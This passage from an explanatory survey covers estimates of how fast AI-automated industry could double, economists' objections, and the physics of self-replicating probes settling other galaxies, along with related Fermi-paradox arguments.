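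| 2017 methods, factories running every hour of the week | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Emergency pace, people consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |
| Every hour of the week, people consume part of the output | 0.57 | 15 months |
| Existing and older methods, chosen to suit robots | 1 to 2 | 4 to 8 months |

The fastest estimates come from dropping things that exist only for human workers, such as offices and drivers' cabs, building cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and, in some cases, reviving old methods. A steel mill in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per tonne than a modern one, which would be an advantage if robot labour were cheap. With free labour, the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as the economy of 2017. Removing offices is the safest of these gains. Nobody has worked out, component by component, how flimsy a machine can be and still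 do its job.

Ores get poorer as mining expands, but this would barely slow growth, because mining is only about 1% of output. Copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages 0.5% now. In an economy five times larger, it might fall to 0.25%, and mines would need twice as much equipment per tonne of copper. Oil is a tighter limit, because the world has already used about half of what it can recover, and the rest could not support a fivefold expansion. Binder estimates that an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

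The method treats each industry's output as interchangeable, so a dollar of machinery can be a crane or a machine for printing chips. The result would therefore not reflect a shortage of one specialised machine. Some processes, such as curing concrete, also take a fixed time however much anyone spends. Shulman thinks such processes could limit growth, though he has not found one that would stop fast growth.

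### Speeds taken from biology

Shulman, and Davidson and Hadshar at Forethought, use living things to estimate how fast automated industry could eventually double. Cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in as little as 12 hours, and duckweed in a couple of days. The two Forethought researchers prefer the comparison with animals that have brains, because a replicator that can build a whole economy must be able to respond to its surroundings. Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the limit for robots' doubling time.

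They also ask whether robots could reach that speed before running out of room to grow. In many industries, cost halves with every one to five doublings of production. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when they wrote, and 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ of them, a billion times as many. Under their middle assumption, growth on that scale would cut the doubling time from a year to a few hours. Under their most aggressive assumption, the doubling time would fall below a second, which is absurd and suggests that the method does not work over such a large range.

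Counting only humanoids also exaggerates the room for growth, because the factories, mines and power stations that robots need are already numerous. Humans use about 10¹³ watts, and 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth is about 10¹⁶ watts, so the whole system could grow about a thousandfold, or ten doublings. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in size, the doubling time would fall from a year to about five weeks.

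The analogy with biology is weak. A rat eats food that other organisms have already made, so its closure is low. Cyanobacteria make their own molecules but never have to produce hardened steel or pure silicon. Larger organisms also tend to multiply more slowly, and human populations grow by at most about 4% a year. Shulman replies that wild animals spend much of their energy finding food, and that farmed chickens with unlimited feed grow larger than wild adults within six weeks. Human children also need years of learning, while an AI can copy what it has learned into a new machine. These replies explain why large animals multiply slowly, but they don't show that factories could multiply quickly. Some organisms copy themselves in days, but it is unknown whether metal machinery could do the same.

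### Getting there from today's factories

The von Neumann growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics* starts from the actual American economy, which makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal to switch to that mix at once. In Binder's account of the results, overall production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

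*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing because few of the robots could do useful work.

The tightest limit on parts is precision gears, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six gears of one kind and four of another, and the world makes about 3 million of the first and 2 million of the second a year. That caps production at about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every gear goes into a humanoid. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

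Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. If each robot ran around the clock and did the work of four people, matching a billion workers would take 25 years at 10 million robots a year. But these figures are for factories run by people, and they leave out robots building robots, which Shulman's argument depends on. They are better read as a forecast for the first few years than as evidence against yearly doubling later.

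Chip production may be harder to scale up than gear production. Shulman points out that a $30,000 AI chip would pay for itself in 300 hours if it did work worth $100 an hour. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment. Even if it had spent all its revenue on expansion, it would have needed about 17 months to duplicate that plant and equipment. Customers would pay far more for chips that could replace skilled workers, so money need not limit how fast production grows.

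Construction time could limit how fast industry doubles. If a plant takes two years to build and capacity must double every year, builders have to start four times as much capacity as they finish. Growing industries can do this, but they need a lot of specialised equipment early on, and a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Shulman answers that chip companies now expand slowly because they fear a fall in demand and need time to train staff, and that AI would ease both problems. This is a good reason to expect faster expansion, but it doesn't show that chip production could double every year from the start.

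### Work that machines cannot do

Many economists expect much slower growth, usually because they doubt that machines will do all the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites earlier economic research in which explosive growth requires full automation, because fast progress on some tasks cannot make up for slow progress on essential ones.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) rejects the premise about physical work. Moravec's paradox is that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as handling objects. The paper assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks, meaning that output cannot grow without limit unless either the amount of that task or the value of doing a little more of it also grows without limit. If computing power is limited, people keep these jobs as long as automating them costs enough. If computing power is unlimited,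 the result requires at least one essential physical task that no amount of computing can automate. That is a strong assumption, because the human body already does all these tasks on about 100 watts.

The economist Daron Acemoglu doubts the premise about cognitive work as well. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), he thinks that AI does well on easy tasks with plenty of training data but may only imitate people on hard ones, and that sectors with little innovation hold back the rest of the economy. In 2024 he estimated that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over ten years. Binder objects that this forecast essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. AI has since moved well beyond them, though in August 2026 Binder still judged it far from able to do everything people do. By then, robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

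Binder also argues that a few hard-to-automate tasks would not slow growth much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. The calculation assumes that all those workers can learn the remaining task and are willing to do it. If nobody had automated the task by then, output could grow only as fast as people could do more of it.

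Another objection is the Baumol effect. As machines make some goods cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on things that are still expensive, such as care by other people. Farming shrank to a small part of rich economies this way. The effect can hold down GDP growth while factories double their output, so a forecast of modest GDP growth need not contradict Binder, who counts physical production. Shulman adds that a service making up 1% of the economy could become 99% of it only after everything else had grown enormously.

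American growth stayed near 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, modern chemistry and computers, as one side of the debate in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* notes. This seems to favour the sceptics, but it cannot show what would happen if machines did every task, because each of these technologies automated only some tasks and workers moved to others.

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Explosive growth commonly means at least 30% a year, which doubles output within about 2.6 years. Binder's calculation does little to change those odds, because it assumes full automation. Vasco Grilo made this criticism when he reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder. Grilo thinks the work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little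 about its likelihood".

### Permission and demand

Governments could forbid the building of automated industry, as many have restricted nuclear power, but Shulman thinks a ban would be much harder to sustain. Nuclear power offered somewhat cheaper electricity, and no country lost a war because it lacked nuclear plants. A country that allowed automated industry could become many times richer and stronger than its neighbours, which would then be under pressure to allow it too. Shulman names the United Arab Emirates as a place that might go first. He also thinks the great powers might agree to slow growth, for example to one doubling a year instead of one a month.

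A small country would struggle to do this alone because its closure would be low. It would have to import chips, gears and machine tools, and the United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips. The few countries that make the scarcest parts could therefore hold back everyone else for a time, but only if they agreed to do so.

Growth also depends on demand. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production. Once the economy had the right mix of industries, reinvesting half the output would double production every 20 months and reach that level in about five and a half years. Growth beyond that point would depend on people wanting new kinds of goods, or on governments and companies wanting more machines for their own sake. Shulman and Binder expect rivalry between states to create much of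 that demand.

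## Self-replicating probes and the settlement of other galaxies

Shortages of energy and materials would eventually limit growth on Earth, but other planets and stars have plenty of both. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds at its destination. Its makers would need to supply materials and energy for only the first few, because every later generation would use local metal and sunlight.

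### Tipler's argument

In 1980, the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler cited the possibility of such probes to argue that humans are alone. In "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist" (also published in Catalan; Tipler, 1981), he assumed that any species able to send signals between stars would soon have a universal constructor with human-level intelligence.

Tipler calculated that a chemical rocket, with help from Jupiter's gravity and a burn close to the Sun, could leave the solar system at 90 kilometres a second, or 0.03% of the speed of light. It would need more than 10,000 years to reach a nearby star, where it could build faster probes. If stars were five light years apart and these probes flew at 5% of light speed, each would travel for 100 years and then spend perhaps another 100 building more probes. The frontier would advance 0.025 light years a year and cross the Galaxy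 in 4 million years. With chemical rockets alone, the crossing would take 300 million years. Both times are short compared with the Galaxy's age of about 10 billion years, so probes from any earlier civilisation should already be here. Tipler saw none and concluded that no civilisation had sent any.

People usually call this puzzle the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked at lunch in 1950 where everybody was. In *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, Gray (2016) shows that Fermi was doubting interstellar travel, not the existence of aliens. In 1975, Michael Hart became the first to publish the argument that aliens do not exist because they are not here. Gray adds that the argument is not a paradox, because it rests on guesses: that travel between stars is feasible, that settlers would fill the Galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among the settled worlds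 and that the settlements would last. Senator William Proxmire nevertheless cited Tipler's version of the argument in 1981 when he cut off NASA's funding for seeking alien signals.

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that prudent civilisations would not build such machines, because any species clever enough to build one would see the danger. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), they calculated that the descendants of one probe, multiplying exponentially, could turn the whole mass of the Galaxy into probes within 2 million years.

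Tipler had already offered a partial answer, that engineers could design a probe so that a copy with errors in its instructions would not work at all. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, compares the risk with cancer. Filling the Galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, often without a malignant tumour. The comparison is reassuring only if building a spacecraft is as reliable as dividing a cell, and a runaway probe could do far more damage than a tumour. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022) describes another safeguard, modelled on the limit to how often a cell can divide. A counter would destroy the probe's memory after a set number of copies, but the counter itself would also have to be copied correctly.

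Prudence is a weak explanation for the absence of probes because it has to hold for every civilisation, and for every group within each one that can afford a probe. Tipler argued in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) that a species worried about losing control of its probes should worry just as much about its biological descendants.

### Taking Mercury apart

Tipler's probes spread from star to star. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked whether a civilisation could also send probes to other galaxies. They assumed that people will eventually be able to engineer any natural process, and that machines can take over any human task. Since cells replicate and brains think, the first assumption implies that people could eventually build self-replicators and artificial intelligence. The second allows a small project to grow into a huge one without more workers.

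The energy for the launch comes from the Sun. Machines dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of thin solar collectors, starting with 1 square kilometre of panels on the surface. The first round works as follows:

- At Mercury's distance, the panels receive about 9 gigawatts of sunlight and deliver a third of it, or 3 gigawatts.
- A tenth of that, 300 megawatts, lifts material into space. Each kilogram takes 9 megajoules, so 33 kilograms leave every second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years.
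- Half of this material is suitable for collectors, which weigh 3.92 kilograms per square metre. It makes about 670 square kilometres of them.

If every five-year round multiplied the area by 670, six rounds would be more than enough to surround the Sun. That would take 30 years, close to the 31 years and 85 days in Armstrong and Sandberg's fuller calculation. Most of the planet would be mined in the last four years.

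On these figures, a collector repays the energy used to make it in less than three days, so the pace depends on the five years that they allow for processing material and moving it into orbit. Efficiency has little effect on the total time. If each round multiplied the collector area by 67 instead of 670, the job would take about 46 years.

The closure of the whole system matters much more. Multiplying by 670 in five years means doubling about every six months, similar to the fastest estimates for automated industry on Earth. But the calculation includes only energy and collectors. Excavators, smelters and launchers would have to multiply just as fast, using rock from Mercury, and Armstrong and Sandberg cover this by assuming full automation. The precedent they cite, NASA's lunar factory, was only a design.

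### Six hours of sunlight

Each probe would fly straight to its own galaxy, since a longer trip through nearly empty space takes more time but hardly any more energy. On arrival, the replicator it carries would take a planet apart, build collectors and send new probes to the stars of that galaxy. Two or three generations would be enough to reach every star, so copying errors would have few chances to build up.

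A large electromagnetic gun would launch the probes, which would use rockets only to slow down. Armstrong and Sandberg considered several kinds of rocket. The launch masses in this table are for a 30-gram replicator.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
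| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The "six hours" of the title is the fusion case. A 15-tonne probe at 80% of light speed has a kinetic energy of 9 × 10²⁰ joules. Two probes for each galaxy make 1.52 billion probes, which need 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules in all. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, the collectors deliver a third of that, and the gun turns half of what it receives into motion:

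1.37 × 10³⁰ / (3.8 × 10²⁶ × 1/3 × 1/2) ≈ 21,600 seconds, or six hours

Six hours is only the time needed to collect the energy. To launch everything in that time, the guns would have to fire 70,000 probes a second. Even if a gun accelerated probes at a million times Earth's gravity, it would have to be about 6 million kilometres long to bring them to 80% of light speed. In *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Sandberg called such guns "feasible but cumbersome" and thought lasers more promising. He also said it would hardly matter if the launch took 15 years.

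The mass of the replicator matters far more. Armstrong and Sandberg arrived at 30 grams by analogy with an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. DNA holds about 10²¹ bits per gram, so storing the instructions is not a problem. But an acorn grows in soil, with air and water, and does not have to smelt metal or build a rocket. A 30-gram machine that could do those things on a bare asteroid would need something close to molecular assemblers, which nobody has built.

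Robert Freitas's 1980 probe design is at the other extreme, with a 500-tonne replicator. *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration* describes how the probe lands on a moon of a giant planet and spends 500 years building a factory, which then makes one copy of the probe every 500 years. Using replicators of this mass would increase the launch time from six hours to 11,400 years, which Armstrong and Sandberg point out is still very short on a cosmic scale.

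Heavier replicators need more fuel as well as more energy. With fission rockets, launching all the 500-tonne replicators would take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms of uranium-235. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that Mercury contains 3 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of uranium of all kinds, so its uranium would run out long before the 938 years were up. A civilisation with heavy replicators would have to use another kind of rocket or send far fewer probes.

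### Surviving the trip

At 99% of light speed, a dust grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the probe can survive anything smaller, and they send enough spares for one to get through. The number needed for each galaxy is

R = exp(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies and a cross-section of 1 square centimetre, R is about 31, which they raise to 40 for safety. Because the formula is exponential, ten times as much dust would require about 700 trillion probes per galaxy.

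Nearer galaxies are much easier to reach. Sandberg told MIRI that a single probe could travel about 3.9 billion light years at the expected density of intergalactic dust. The local supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, is only about 110 million light years across, so probes could cross it even if the dust were 36 times denser. Inside a galaxy, dust can be millions of times denser, and an unshielded probe at this speed might travel only a few thousand light years.

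The assumed cross-section is harder to defend. At the density of water, a 15-tonne probe with a cross-section of 1 square centimetre would be 150 kilometres long, and Sandberg concedes that very long probes start to be hit from the side. With a more practical cross-section of 1 square metre, a probe at 99% of light speed would meet a dangerous grain every 390,000 light years, less than a sixth of the way to the Andromeda galaxy. The fusion probe is slower, so only heavier and rarer grains threaten it, but it would still need a shield to cross billions of light years. Sandberg said that informal, unpublished calculations he made with Armstrong suggested that shields could work if engineers can build with atomic precision.

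Slowing down takes a lot of fuel because a rocket must also slow the fuel it has not yet burned. For a fusion rocket stopping from 80% of light speed, the starting mass is about 450,000 times the final mass, so a 30-gram replicator needs a probe of around 15 tonnes. Halving the exhaust speed would square that ratio and raise the probe's mass to about 6 million tonnes. Sandberg advises critics to focus on rocket efficiency and the mass of the replicator. By his estimate, a 45% loss of efficiency would increase the time needed to launch 500-tonne replicators to a billion years.

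A magnetic sail might avoid the problem. The sail is a superconducting loop whose magnetic field drags against the thin gas of the target galaxy. Sandberg cites an estimate that it could slow a probe from 99% of light speed to ordinary interplanetary speeds in about two centuries, using almost no fuel.

The probe must also still work when it arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that if its contents can stay inert on a trip between stars, they can probably do so on a longer one. But a trip to a nearby star at 10% of light speed takes about 50 years, and the farthest trips in their plan take billions. Some of their fuels would not last that long. Tritium, half of the fusion fuel, has a half-life of about 12 years, and uranium-235's is about 700 million years. Helium-3 could replace the tritium, and a reactor might breed new fuel from longer-lived uranium-238. Sandberg lists a power source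 that lasts long enough among the problems that need more work.

*Fermi and Lotka* (2018) argues more generally that probes would face so many hazards that they might spread no more easily than living species do. The argument is an analogy with biology and includes no failure rate for machines. But no machine has come close to running for a million years, so there is also little evidence that probes would spread more easily than species.

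### Why nobody has arrived

If humans could settle other galaxies, so could other civilizations. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light, launched 2 billion years ago, could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. Probes travelling at 99% of light speed, launched 5 billion years ago, could have reached us from 388 million.

If each galaxy produces p expanding civilisations on average, the chance that none has arisen in N galaxies is exp(−pN). For the Milky Way alone, a p of 0.1 gives a 90% chance that nobody has come. For 2.6 million galaxies, p would have to be about one in 25 million for the same chance. This counts only civilisations that choose to expand, but Armstrong and Sandberg think that many would, because expansion takes so few resources that one small group could do it, whether to settle new worlds, escape its rulers or get there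 before a rival. They also note that probes could easily stay hidden, so the lack of visible probes doesn't prove that nobody came.

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the silence is unsurprising. Estimates of the number of civilisations usually multiply several factors, such as the chance that life begins, using a single best guess for each. This hides how uncertain the guesses are. In their example, multiplying 100 billion stars by nine factors of 0.1 gives 100 civilisations, with practically no chance of an empty galaxy. If each factor is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the average is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21%.

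Using realistic uncertainties, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts the chance that we are alone at between 53% and 99.6% for the Galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. Including billions of other galaxies lowers the chance only moderately, because current knowledge allows that life could be so rare that none of them contain it. Armstrong and Sandberg's argument that probes could have reached us from millions of galaxies therefore only slightly weakens the case that we see no probes because we are alone.

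Robin Hanson and three co-authors proposed in 2021 that expanding civilisations exist but have not reached us yet. They call these civilisations "grabby aliens", meaning ones that spread fast, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent others from arising there. They begin by noting that humans seem to have appeared early, since many stars will shine for trillions of years. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, later species cannot appear, so we should expect to find ourselves early. If these civilisations expand at nearly the speed of light, we would not see them coming. Hanson and his co-authors estimate that there is about one such civilisation per million galaxies and that 40–50% of the universe is already occupied. Their model assumes that intelligence evolves through several very unlikely steps, an assumption other researchers dispute.

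Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, does without that assumption. His model has three parameters: the rate λ at which a galaxy launches a self-spreading wave of machines, the speed u of the wave, and the earliest time at which launches can happen. In a universe that did not expand, the fraction of galaxies filled after a time T would be

f = 1 − exp(−λT − (π/3)nλu³T⁴)

where n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume. The first term covers launches from within a galaxy and the second covers waves from outside. The second grows as T⁴ because each wave fills a volume that grows as T³ while new waves keep starting. Kipping then solves the equations for the real, expanding universe.

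If settlement waves travel at 10% of light speed and could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one galaxy in a million launching a wave would be enough to fill half of all galaxies by now. If waves could start only at 7.3 billion years, which allows for the age of the oldest known rocky planets and the time that evolution took on Earth, the required share rises to one in 240,000. Near light speed, with the earlier start, one in a billion is enough. The unfilled share falls exponentially with the launch rate λ, so ten times as many launches would take the universe from half full to 99.9% full.

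Our existence does not rule out a nearly full universe. Kipping assumes that filled galaxies contain no observers like us, so we would find ourselves in an empty one however few remained. What we can infer from our existence depends on how we reason from it, and Kipping acknowledges that there is no agreed theory for doing so. Under the self-indication assumption, a universe with more observers is more likely to be ours. If observers appear in proportion to λ, their number varies as λ exp(−kλ), where k depends on the speed and the start time. This number is largest when 63% of galaxies are full, because observers are scarce both when launches are rare and when launches are so common that few empty galaxies remain. The 63% figure also assumes that probes can survive the trip. If none can, the universe could have many civilisations and still look empty from here.
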